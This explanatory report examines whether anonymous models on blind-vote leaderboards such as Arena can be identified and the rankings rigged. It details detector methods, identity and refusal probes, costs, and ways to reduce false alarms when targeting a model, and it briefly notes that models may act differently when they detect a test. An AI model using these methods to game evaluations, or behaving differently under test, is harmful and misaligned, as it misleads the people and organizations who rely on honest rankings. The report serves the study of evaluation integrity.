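# Can anonymized AI models in public evaluations be identified and gamed?

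## How blind comparisons of AI models work

Arena is a public website where people compare anonymous AI models. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and took its present name in 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena uses millions of these votes to compute a ranking, which AI companies cite to show how good their models are. The ranking depends on voters not knowing which model wrote each answer. A voter who can tell may be judging the company instead of the answer, or may be voting to raise a particular model's rank, and the published rating would not show this.

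### One battle, step by step

Each comparison on Arena, called a battle, starts with a prompt that the visitor writes. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that set out the method, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explained that they left the prompt box empty to collect varied requests that resemble real use. The empty box also lets an attacker ask whatever question best reveals a model's identity.

Arena then draws two models and displays both answers, labeling one model A and the other B. Before voting, the visitor can ask the pair further questions. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how voters' standards have changed, lists four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts toward the official ranking only if the voter cast it while the models were still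 anonymous, and the site draws a new pair after every vote, even within the same chat. Without a new pair, a voter could learn the names in one round and vote knowing them in the next. Arena also lets users pick two models by name, but excludes those votes from the ranking.

Random selection helps protect against manipulation because an attacker can't choose which models appear in a battle. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each public model in rotation normally has an equal chance of appearing, and every battle must include at least one public model. If 100 models were in rotation with equal chances, any one of them would appear in about one battle in fifty, since each battle has two models. An attacker targeting one model has to keep starting battles until it appears, and each start is an interaction even if the attacker doesn't vote.

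Models sometimes state their own names, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations containing words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". Arena still runs a filter of this sort. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* for January 2026 lists "identity leak detection" among the checks it now applies more consistently across all votes.

In a newer kind of battle, voters can also draw on the earlier part of a chat. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its direct chats, in which a person talks to a model of their choice, into battles between two randomly drawn models. It has counted the votes since May. Arena found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same organization as the model used earlier in the chat, and it now estimates that advantage and removes it from the ratings. Arena did not explain what caused the advantage. Voters may have recognized a familiar style, or a model may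 continue text from a related model more smoothly.

### What the hidden names are for

Hiding the models' names keeps voters from favoring a model because they pay for ChatGPT, say, or marking one down because they dislike Meta. It also obstructs adversarial votes, which are meant to move a particular model's rank rather than record a judgment of quality. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers from Google, ETH Zurich and other institutions, argues that anonymity makes such voting much harder, but also reports that classifiers could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy.

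Brand loyalty can bias votes even when voters are only guessing which model wrote an answer, and it can tilt thousands of honest voters slightly in the same direction without anyone planning it. Targeted voting takes effort and fairly reliable identification, but a small group can do it.

A high rank on Arena is valuable to developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, described Arena as the de facto standard for comparing generative models, with great influence over the press, the industry and academic research. It also noted that benchmarks in general steer funding decisions. Arena tells its voters that their preferences have already changed how developers train models and which models they release.

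In April 2025, Meta entered Arena with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customized to please human voters, which gives some idea of how much developers care about the results. Meta did not need to identify any models or cast false votes to do this. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made the customization clearer, and announced that it was updating its policies.

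### From votes to ratings

A plain win percentage would be a poor basis for a ranking, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each AI model gets one number, its rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. With a as the rating of model A and b as the rating of model B:

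P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

The predicted chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their ratings, so adding 50 points to every model would not change any predictions. If two models have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. A 400-point lead gives the higher-rated model ten-to-one odds, or about a 91% chance.

A model rated 1300 should beat one rated 1270 in about 54% of the battles that have a winner. The gap b − a is −30, so the expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−30/400)), or about 0.543. Few people would notice a difference this small in casual use.

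Chiang and colleagues write the same curve using the constant e and much smaller coefficients. Arena then scales up the coefficients and adds 1,000 to each so they resemble chess ratings, a step it calls purely cosmetic.

A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, weighting the battles to correct for some pairs having met more often than others. Arena at first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two ratings after each match. It switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023 because, as Chiang and colleagues explain, the newer coefficients are better statistical estimates. The switch also affects manipulation, because Bradley–Terry fits all the results at once, regardless of their order, so an adversarial vote from last month counts as much as one from this morning.

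The top models have similar scores. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had 427 models on its text leaderboard. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven ahead of second place. The model in fifteenth place had 1,493, so by the formula the leader should beat it only 55% of the time. Fifth and tenth place were six points apart, which gives the fifth-place model a predicted win rate of 51% against the tenth. In the category for software and IT prompts, first and second place were one point apart (Arena, 2026).

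When two models are about evenly matched, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven rating points, which was the leader's entire margin. If a model has been in 10,000 battles against opponents of about its own strength, turning 100 of its losses into wins would raise its rating by roughly that much, as long as the opponents' ratings stayed the same.

Beside each model's raw rank, Arena publishes a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst position that the margins of error allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above the model's own highest. Arena treats models with overlapping spreads as tied, so a careful reader will make little of a six-point gap. But the site sorts models by raw rank, which has no ties, so only one company can say that it came first.

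### Three different secrets

People use "anonymous" for three separate things on Arena, and arguments about gaming often slide from one to another.

Which listed model wrote a given answer is the secret kept for the shortest time, and it is the one that protects the votes. Arena hides the model's identity from the voter until the vote, usually for a few minutes. Identifying the model before then is called de-anonymization. The most common tool for this is a detector, a classifier that predicts whether an answer came from a particular target model, or which of several models produced it.

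Developers put unreleased models on Arena under aliases, and in those battles the name shown after the vote is only the alias. A regular visitor might learn to recognize such a model by its style without knowing who made it. The developer's identity can stay secret until the model is released, and in the meantime the public guesses. A correct guess allows brand loyalty to influence votes again. Someone who only wants to vote the model up or down can do so by recognizing the aliased model, without knowing its developer.

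The information that stays hidden longest is which variants a developer has tested. Arena lets developers test several variants of a model before release, reports the results to them privately, and then takes the test models down. It adds a score to the public table only for a model the developer later releases, so outsiders may never learn how many variants did worse. This raises concerns about best-of-N submission, in which a developer tests several variants privately and publishes only the top scorer, whose score may be partly due to luck. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that any boost from luck fades as new votes come in.

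A leak can therefore be useful as well as harmful, and the same detector could serve both purposes. Voters who can identify the models in a battle can rig the ranking more easily, but developers also have a harder time hiding private testing when outsiders can trace codenamed variants to them, as Singh and colleagues did with Meta's.

### Who might exploit a leak

A developer has an obvious reason to vote for its own model and is best placed to recognize it. It can study the model's internals to find prompts that produce unusual answers, or train the model to give such answers. The same company often has a reason to vote against competitors' models too, because lowering their ranks can raise its own. It has only slightly less to work with when identifying those models, since anyone can question a public model thousands of times and use the answers to train a detector.

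Fans of a company or a model are more numerous but worse equipped. They have no product to sell, and many would not consider their actions manipulation. They are also the most likely to act on a wrong guess about a model's identity, and wrong guesses partly cancel the effect of right ones.

Bettors also have a motive to manipulate the ranking. Prediction markets such as Polymarket have taken wagers on which company's model will top Arena's ranking on a given date. Bettors win if the company they bet on has the top model when the market settles, even if another model is better or soon takes the lead. With a seven-point lead at stake, a temporary change in rank could be easier to achieve than a lasting one.

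All four groups have motives for an attack, but Arena stated in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* that it knew of no attempt up to that time to manipulate the live leaderboard by adversarial voting.

### Tests with nothing to vote on

Many evaluations don't have this problem because they score answers by correctness, so someone who recognizes a model's style can't change its score. Chiang and colleagues sort benchmarks by whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and by whether the score comes from a known correct answer or from someone's preference. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, have fixed questions and answer keys. Programming contests such as Codeforces supply fresh problems and score programs by whether they pass a set of tests.

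Such tests have their own weaknesses. Questions can end up in the training data, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet, reports that Arena made the second point when it announced new funding in October 2026. Voting sites have a different problem, which is that voters can recognize the model.

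Answer keys also can't grade much of what people ask AI to do. No key can settle which of two condolence letters is kinder or which of two posters looks better. Some benchmarks, such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, give models a fixed set of open-ended questions and use another AI model in place of human voters to approximate human preference. Like a human voter, the judging model may recognize which model wrote an answer.

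### The voting sites at the end of 2026

Arena sells evaluations to customers that include the laboratories whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that this service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. At about the same time, Arena (2026) reported totals of more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, with over 10 million users a month. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, IT之家 reported.

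Besides chat, Arena uses the battle format for web search, documents, images, image editing, video and web development. Each has its own ranking, and voters compare outputs from unnamed models. Video battles used to run on the chat platform Discord, where users could also see and vote on the results of other people's prompts. Since video voting moved to Arena's own site, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

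Some of the newest rankings rely less on a choice between A and B. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, scores models on multi-step tasks partly by what happens during the work, such as whether users download the files or have to correct the model. Arena's *Product Changelog* also lists a factuality ranking from July and an Alignment Index from October, which tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and false reports of finished work. These measures are harder for an adversarial voter to manipulate, though a user could still fake a correction. AutoEvals, also added in July, ranks models with software built on millions of past Arena preferences, so any bias in the old votes could carry over.

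Yupp, a competitor of Arena, let people try many models free and sold the resulting evaluations to AI laboratories. It drew more than 1.3 million users but announced its closure on March 31, 2026, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). LLM Stats, another competitor, runs blind comparisons of text, code, images, video and audio, and also reveals the models' names after the vote. It rates models with TrueSkill, which estimates each model's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. The published score is the estimated skill minus three times the uncertainty, so a new model with a short run of wins, whether honest or rigged, starts low in the table and has to keep winning to climb.

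## Experiments that identify models from ordinary answers and images

Language models differ in their typical wording and layout, so a classifier can learn to identify a model from its ordinary answers, without anyone asking the model its name. Researchers have tried methods ranging from counting words to retraining a small language model, and most report accuracies between about 70% and 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. In some, the classifier decides whether one particular model wrote an answer, while in others it has to pick the right model out of 25. Some tests also use prompts for which the classifier's training data already included dozens of answers.

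### Counting words in answers to a single prompt

The simplest detectors count words. A bag-of-words representation lists how often each word appears in an answer and ignores the order, so "the dog chased the cat" becomes two of "the" and one each of "dog", "chased" and "cat". TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, starts from the same counts but gives more weight to words that few answers contain. In its textbook form:

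weight of a word = (times it appears in this answer) × log(N / n)

Here N is the number of answers in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If every answer contains "the", then N / n is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so "the" gets no weight. A word found in one answer out of a hundred gets a large weight.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* combined these numbers using logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The regression gives each word a positive or negative coefficient, adds up the contributions of all the words in an answer, and converts the total into a probability that the target model wrote the answer.

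They used 22 models from Arena and eight kinds of prompt: ordinary chat in English, Chinese, Spanish, Indonesian and Persian, plus coding, mathematics and requests for harmful content. For each kind, they took 200 prompts and collected 50 answers to each prompt from every model. They built a separate detector for each combination of prompt and target model, using the target's 50 answers and 50 drawn at random from the other models. They trained each detector on 80 of these answers and tested it on the other 20, where guessing would be right half the time.

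For the seven models with detailed English results in the paper, bag-of-words detectors classified 92.0% to 95.8% of answers correctly, depending on the target, and TF-IDF detectors 88.4% to 94.4%. Even a detector that used only answer length was right about 70% of the time. Prompts in mathematics, coding and languages other than English generally worked better than English chat, and with the best prompts accuracy exceeded 95% for every model. This variation helps an attacker on Arena, who can test many prompts in advance and use only the most revealing ones.

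The data is cheap to collect. The researchers put the cost at no more than $2.20 per prompt for 50 answers from each of 30 models. But each detector works for only one prompt, such as a question asking for the center of a particular circle. An attacker has to pay again for each new prompt or keep reusing old ones, and a site can easily spot repeated prompts.

### Which features give a model away

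Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a single classifier to work on any prompt. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), using 10,000 per chatbot for training and the rest for testing. To build the classifier, they further trained an existing neural network that turns text into a list of numbers. The classifier named the right chatbot for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

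To find out where the signal was, they removed one kind of information at a time and retrained the classifier. Without punctuation and formatting, accuracy fell only to 95.1%. When they also shuffled the words in each answer, accuracy was still 88.9%. Shuffling the letters reduced it to 39.1%. Most of the signal is therefore in which words a model uses and how often, which explains why simple word counts work so well.

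Some very common words help identify the chatbots. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four. TF-IDF gives such words little weight, which may be why plain word counts did slightly better in the one-prompt experiments. Readers can more easily notice that ChatGPT favored "certainly", "overall" and "such as", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". A logistic regression on TF-IDF features of single words and word pairs distinguished the five chatbots with 85.5% accuracy.

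Layout also helps identify a model. Sun and colleagues replaced all the text with a placeholder and kept only the headings, bold type, lists and similar elements. The classifier still identified the right chatbot 73.1% of the time. It was right about half the time when given only the first word or word fragment of an answer.

These habits are hard to suppress with instructions. Among four smaller open models, the classifier's accuracy was 96.3% on normal answers, 93.0% when the prompt asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when it asked for plain text without formatting. The habits also persist across different kinds of prompts. When Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection of prompts and tested them on three others, including two of real user conversations, accuracy stayed between 88% and 99%.

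Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Training two models on the same text also makes them write more alike. Sun and colleagues trained the untuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on the same conversations generated by ChatGPT. Accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% before this training to 59.8% after it.

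A classifier of this kind also can't label an answer as coming from a model outside its training data. When Sun and colleagues trained the classifier without Grok and tested it on Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Arena regularly adds new models, so an attacker using a month-old classifier would sometimes vote for a new model by mistake, and the classifier could mistake most new models for the same one or two known ones.

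### Twenty-five models and a check on the live site

Arena has far more than five chatbots in rotation. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a classifier to choose among 25 models. They trained it on each model's answers to up to 4,000 prompts from two public collections of questions, then tested it on 1,000 answers per model to prompts it had not seen. Its first choice was right 79% of the time, compared with 4% for random guessing. The right model was among its top five choices 97% of the time. Halving the training data lowered its accuracy by only about two percentage points.

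A model's answers on Arena might differ from those it gives through its own programming interface, because Arena may use other settings or hidden instructions. Min and colleagues therefore collected some answers from Arena, in the mode where users pick two models by name, so they knew which model had written each answer. They tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2 9B. On new prompts, the classifier was right for 161 of 180 answers, or 89%. Its score ranged from 22 to 30 out of 30 across the six combinations of model and question source.

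This is the most direct evidence that a detector trained elsewhere works on Arena, but it covers only three of the 25 models, and the average for these three may be higher than for the rest.

An attacker probably doesn't need to know which randomness settings Arena uses, because a model's habits barely change with them. Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish answers that one model had produced under different settings, and their classifier was right at most 60% of the time when choosing between two settings.

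### Training a detector on near-copies

Word counts work less well when models write alike. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, built a detector that learns from imitations of the target model. The name is short for interpolated preference learning. The method has six steps:

1. **Collect answers.** Cho and Kim put 1,400 prompts to 12 models. They used 1,000 prompts for training, 200 for choosing the best version of the detector and 200 for the final test.
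2. **Find the closest rival.** For each training prompt, a program compares the other models' answers with the target's and picks the one most similar in meaning. Researchers call such an example a hard negative, because it is wrong but easily mistaken for the real thing.
3. **Make a copy.** They train a small open model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, on the target's answers until it imitates them. This is the copy model.
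4. **Blend the copy with the original.** They mix the copy's internal parameters with those that Phi-4-mini had before the training. The blend writes somewhat like the target, and a single number, α, controls how much.
5. **Train on triplets.** The detector is another small language model, which gives each answer a score. It learns from sets of three answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the target's score to the top, the blend's to the middle and the rival's to the bottom.
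6. **Make it harder.** Training starts with α at 0.5 and continues with α at 0.75, where the imitations are closer. If the detector still scores the rival above the target on some prompt, training drops the blend for that prompt and works on the easier comparison first.

The blend in step 4 is a weighted average of every parameter in the model:

blended parameters = (1 − α) × original parameters + α × copy's parameters

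Setting α = 0 gives the unmodified Phi-4-mini, and α = 1 gives the full copy. Cho and Kim checked that the blends in between are intermediate. As α rose, the blended model assigned steadily higher probability to the target's answers, and its output grew more similar to them.

Step 5 uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, this time with answers in place of models. If f is the detector's score, then for each pair of answers the training minimizes

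loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(f(lower) − f(higher))))

where "higher" is the answer that ought to score higher. The loss is close to zero when that answer is far ahead and grows when it falls behind. A triplet contains three such pairs, and the comparison between the target and the rival gets the most weight.

The imitations seem to help. A detector trained only on pairs of target and rival answers averaged 86.3% across three target models. Adding the blended answers raised this to 91.4%, and the full method reached 95.1%. Each target model required about $1.14 of extra computing.

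### How the detector did on newer and closely matched models

In the main test, the detector scores two answers to the same new prompt, one from the target model and one from another model, and the higher-scoring answer counts as its choice. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows results for three target models on real Arena prompts.

| Target model | Bag-of-words | InterPol | InterPol without the prompt | InterPol against similarly rated models |
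|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 90.8% | 87.9% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 100% | 98.9% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.1% | 94.6% | 98.1% | 98.9% |

Cho and Kim report an average relative improvement in accuracy of 32% over earlier methods, but that average includes detectors that use only length. An ordinary neural classifier did better than those, with accuracy of 89.8% for GPT-4o, 90.8% for Gemini and 88.3% for Claude. InterPol beat it by one percentage point for GPT-4o and by six to nine for Gemini and Claude.

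A detector could also score well by picking the answer that fits the prompt better, without identifying the model that wrote it. To rule this out, Cho and Kim hid the prompt and had the detector score each answer alone. Accuracy fell by about three points for GPT-4o, hardly changed for Gemini and rose for Claude, so most of the signal is in the answers themselves.

The original 12 models ranged from small open ones to the best commercial ones, and a strong model is easy to tell from a weak one. Cho and Kim therefore repeated the test with the three targets and five other highly ranked models, whose Arena ratings in November 2025 lay within 12 points of each other. Results for GPT-4o and Claude held up, but Gemini's fell to 80.6%, below the ordinary neural classifier's 85.1%. Most of the errors involved two rivals. The detector picked Gemini's answer 70.5% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.1,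 and only 58% of the time against GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Cho and Kim don't explain this, but given what Sun and colleagues found, Gemini and these two rivals may have learned from similar text.

Models from the same company can be just as hard to tell apart. The detector distinguished GPT-4o from GPT-4o mini 74% of the time. A larger language model did better on this pair. When Cho and Kim showed it a few examples and asked which answer was GPT-4o's, it was right 87% of the time.

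After training against seven other models, the detector averaged 92.9% accuracy against those seven and still averaged 85.4% against nine that weren't in its training data. It also identified a more recent model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for bag-of-words and 82.1% for TF-IDF. All the prompts were in English and called for a single answer, whereas Arena also includes longer conversations and many other languages.

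### Why the accuracy figures are hard to compare

Bag-of-words detectors scored 92% to 96% in one experiment and 71% to 89% in another. The main difference is that the higher-scoring detectors were trained on many answers to the same prompt they were tested on, while the lower-scoring ones were trained on 1,000 prompts and tested on new ones. The experiments also targeted different models. Someone who reuses the same few prompts on Arena should expect results closer to the higher range. Asking something new each time would put them in the lower range unless they had a better detector.

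| Experiment | What the detector had to decide | Prompts in the test | Guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation*, bag-of-words, English | Did the target write this answer? | Same as in training | 50% | 92–96% |
| Cho and Kim, InterPol, Arena prompts | Which of these two answers is the target's? | New | 50% | 91–100% |
| Sun and colleagues | Which of five chatbots wrote this? | New | 20% | 97% |
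| Min and colleagues | Which of 25 models wrote this? | New | 4% | 79% |

The number of options matters even more. Suppose a detector scores the target's answer above any single rival's answer 95% of the time. To pick the target out of 25 models, it has to get all 24 such comparisons right. If its errors were independent, it would do this only 29% of the time (0.95^24). The true figure would be higher because errors tend to occur together, as an untypical answer from the target scores below many rivals' answers at once. Still, picking the right model 79% of the time among 25 may well be a better performance than 95% between two.

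The two-way test also always pairs an answer by the target with one by another model. On Arena, both answers are usually by other models, and an attacker needs a fixed cutoff score that works for every prompt to recognize that the target is absent. Cho and Kim also report a measure closer to this situation, the chance that a random answer by the target scores higher than a random answer by another model, even if the answers are to different prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the detector never missed in the two-way test, this chance was 97.9%.

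### False alarms when the target is rare

Any one model appears in few battles, so even a low rate of false alarms can make a large share of identifications wrong. The vote records researchers have used to simulate attacks cover 129 models. If every model were equally likely to appear, a given target would be in about 1.6% of battles.

Take a detector that recognizes 95% of the target's answers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else's. In 10,000 battles, an attacker would see 20,000 answers:

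- About 155 answers come from the target, and the detector flags 147 of them.
- The other 19,845 answers come from other models, and the detector flags 5% of those, or about 992.

Only 147 of the 1,139 alarms (13%) are right, so a detector that its makers could fairly call 95% accurate would be wrong in about seven of every eight alarms.

The false alarms waste votes, but they don't necessarily defeat the attack. If they were spread evenly, each of the other 128 models would get about eight mistaken votes while the target got 147, so the target would still gain. But the attacker would have to cast nearly eight votes in total for each one that helped the target, which is a serious problem if the site limits votes per account or checks for odd voting patterns. The errors may also be spread unevenly. If the detector often mistakes a closely related model for the target, the attacker will promote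 both.

An attacker can reduce false alarms by voting only when the detector is very confident. If the detector still caught 95% of the target's answers, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7% for half the alarms to be right. Arena also lets the attacker ask a second question before voting. If the errors on the two questions were independent, requiring an alarm on both would cut false alarms from 5% to 0.25% and still catch 90% of the target's appearances. About three quarters of the alarms would then be right. In practice the errors would probably overlap somewhat, since a model that resembles the target on one question may resemble it on the next.

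The simulations in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* seem to leave this problem out. The paper assumes 5% false alarms and 5% misses, and in an appendix, varying the detector's accuracy between 90% and 100% makes little difference to the attack. But the reported vote counts look too small to include false alarms. In one run with 90% accuracy, the simulated attacker voted in 1,383 of 100,000 interactions (1.4%), almost exactly 90% of the target's share of battles. With a false alarm rate of 10% per answer, the attacker should have voted in about a fifth of all interactions. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy. If the simulation counted only correct alarms, it understates how many votes a real attacker would cast and how conspicuous the attack would be.

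### Identifying image models

Image leaderboards also show voters two unnamed results, but many of these leaderboards choose the prompts, so an attacker can't prepare a detector for a prompt of their own. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* that this restriction does little to prevent identification. They collected 280 prompts from the image leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and generated 30 images per prompt with each of 22 models.

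The method works because one model's images for a given prompt tend to look alike. If a model is asked several times for a rainy street with umbrellas, it tends to repeat the same composition, colors and brushwork, which differ from another model's. The attacker copies the prompt shown on the leaderboard and has every candidate model generate a few images from it. An image encoder, a type of neural network, turns each image into a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space, with similar images close together. The attacker averages the points for each model's images to get a central point, or centroid, and checks which centroid is nearest to the leaderboard image.

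With 30 images per model, the nearest centroid belonged to the right model 91% of the time, compared with under 5% for guessing. The right model was among the nearest three 97.5% of the time. This method needs no training, while the best classifier that Naseh and colleagues trained on 44,000 images made from other prompts reached only 55% on the leaderboard's prompts. As with the bag-of-words results, detectors do best when they have examples of how each model responds to the exact prompt.

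An earlier version by Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025), *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, used 19 models and reached 87% accuracy. Related image models were easier to tell apart than related text models. The method confused two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 only about 3% of the time.

Naseh and colleagues also report 99% accuracy when the attacker only wants to know whether one particular model made an image. That figure follows almost entirely from the method's 91% accuracy at picking the right model out of 22. Each time the method names the wrong model, it gets two of the 22 yes-or-no questions wrong, one about the model that made the image and one about the model it named. The 9.1% error rate therefore becomes 2 × 9.1% / 22, or 0.8%, which gives 99.2% accuracy. Someone who always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time.

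The false alarm rate is more informative, particularly for an attacker who can't query every model. Naseh and colleagues tested a version that uses only the target's images and flags any picture close enough to their centroid. With a strict cutoff, it wrongly flagged 6% of other models' images and missed 35% of the target's. If all 22 models appeared equally often, about one in three flagged images would come from the target. Results varied widely between targets. The method worked very well for Playground v2.5 and GPT-Image-1 but poorly for Qwen-Image, where it wrongly flagged 31% of other models' images.

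Some prompts make models easier to identify than others. Naseh and colleagues scored each prompt by the share of models whose images form a clearly separate cluster. Prompts that name a strong style, such as an oil painting or an anime portrait, tend to score high, and general ones such as "landscape" or "logo" score low. On 30 prompts with a perfect score, the method correctly identified the model behind every image. An attacker could choose prompts like these on platforms where users can write their own, such as Arena.

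The cost is higher than for text. Generating one image from each of the commercial models in the test costs about $1.08. Five images per model cost about $5.40 and give roughly 85% accuracy, while ten cost about $10.80 and come close to the full 91%. The attacker can use the same reference images for both pictures in a battle but needs a new set for each new prompt. At $5.40 each, a thousand battles would cost $5,400, and the attacker would have to wait for 110 images before every vote. A company promoting its own product could easily afford that, though a fan probably would not bother.

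A language model's writing habits become much harder to recognize when an image model turns its text into a picture. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had four models describe the same 10,000 images, and a classifier identified which model wrote each description 99.5% of the time. Accuracy was still 93% when descriptions from three of the models were reduced to keywords, so the models differ in what they mention as well as how they phrase it. The researchers then gave the full descriptions from those three models to image generators and trained a classifier to identify the describing model from the resulting pictures. It was right at most 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The pictures had lost many of the differences in detail, color, texture and layout between the models' descriptions.

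## Identifying a model by questions, refusals, knowledge cutoffs and planted marks

Questions designed to identify a model can reveal more about it than ordinary requests do. A model may give its name if asked directly. A harmful request shows how it refuses, and a question about recent news tests where its knowledge ends. Developers can also identify their own models by keeping copies of the models' answers or by training a recognizable mark into a model.

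### Asking the model what it is

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports results for five identity questions, each put to every model 1,000 times. An answer counted as a success if it contained the name of the model or its developer. "Who are you?" succeeded more than 90% of the time for all seven models in the paper's main results, but for only 13 of the 21 models in its appendix. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave a correct name 16% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash never did.

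Rephrasing the question often helps. "What is your model name?" worked 99.9% of the time on the same version of GPT-4o. For 19 of the 21 models, at least one of the five questions worked more than 90% of the time. An attacker targeting one model could find the best question in advance.

When asked which model it is, a model usually gives only its family, such as "Llama", which doesn't distinguish the 8-billion-parameter version from the 405-billion one. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tested 42 models and found only one that gave its exact version, an early release from the French company Mistral. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes 320 trials with four newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They gave the right family in 314 trials but never their exact model name.

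These success rates also leave out false alarms, in which another model gives the target's name by mistake. The method has a more basic problem on Arena, where a filter discards votes cast after a model names itself.

### Why models give the wrong name

A language model learns its own name only from text, and developers usually add examples that give the correct name late in training. If they add too few, the model may give whatever name was most common in its training text. Some developers also train on answers from other companies' models, which can include statements such as "I am ChatGPT". Pasquini and colleagues think such training is usually why models such as SOLAR, from the Korean company Upstage, named OpenAI or one of its products.

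Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that seven of 27 models (26%) misidentified themselves. To check for plagiarism, they compared the answers of each of these seven models with those of the model it had identified itself as. The answers differed a good deal, so the researchers concluded that the models were making up plausible identities and were not copies. The comparison makes a relabeled copy unlikely, but the training data could still have included some of the other model's answers.

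The problem has persisted. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models (27%) named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) used 12 prompts that hid the identity question in a story, a picture or an unrelated puzzle. If a model evaded the question, another AI model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. Across 16 models, the share of conversations that ended with a flatly wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82%. A plain question should produce fewer errors, since these prompts were designed to confuse the models. The error rate can also change sharply between versions. It fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that developers may have trained the later versions more heavily on their identity.

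Whoever runs a model can also change its answer with a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. The prompt can give the model a false name or forbid it to give any name. A developer testing a codenamed model has a reason to do this, so neither a name nor a refusal to give one is good evidence of who made the model.

Even a wrong answer can identify a model if it is distinctive. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered "Phi". Google's Gemma models declined to answer, and their sentence about protecting their internal architecture appeared in no other model's response. An attacker who has collected such answers in advance can match an anonymous model's answer to them, whether or not it is true.

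### How models refuse

Developers choose which requests their models should refuse and train them on different examples of refusals, so models differ in how readily they refuse and what they write when they do. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 8B complied at least partly with 8% of the prompts, and Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode with 38%. When refusing, GPT-4o gave no reason 92% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92% of the time.

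A fingerprint must be stable as well as distinctive. When the researchers collected answers again from 13 of the models, partly with new prompts, each model's style of refusing was nearly unchanged, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two collections. Pasquini and colleagues say system prompts also have little effect, because a model told to act as a fitness coach will still refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

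The bag-of-words tests in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* included harmful requests, such as one for a plan to hack into a government database. These were among the most revealing prompts, although Li, Wang and colleagues did not try to identify models from their refusals. Many refusals are short and formulaic, which probably makes them easy to tell apart by counting words.

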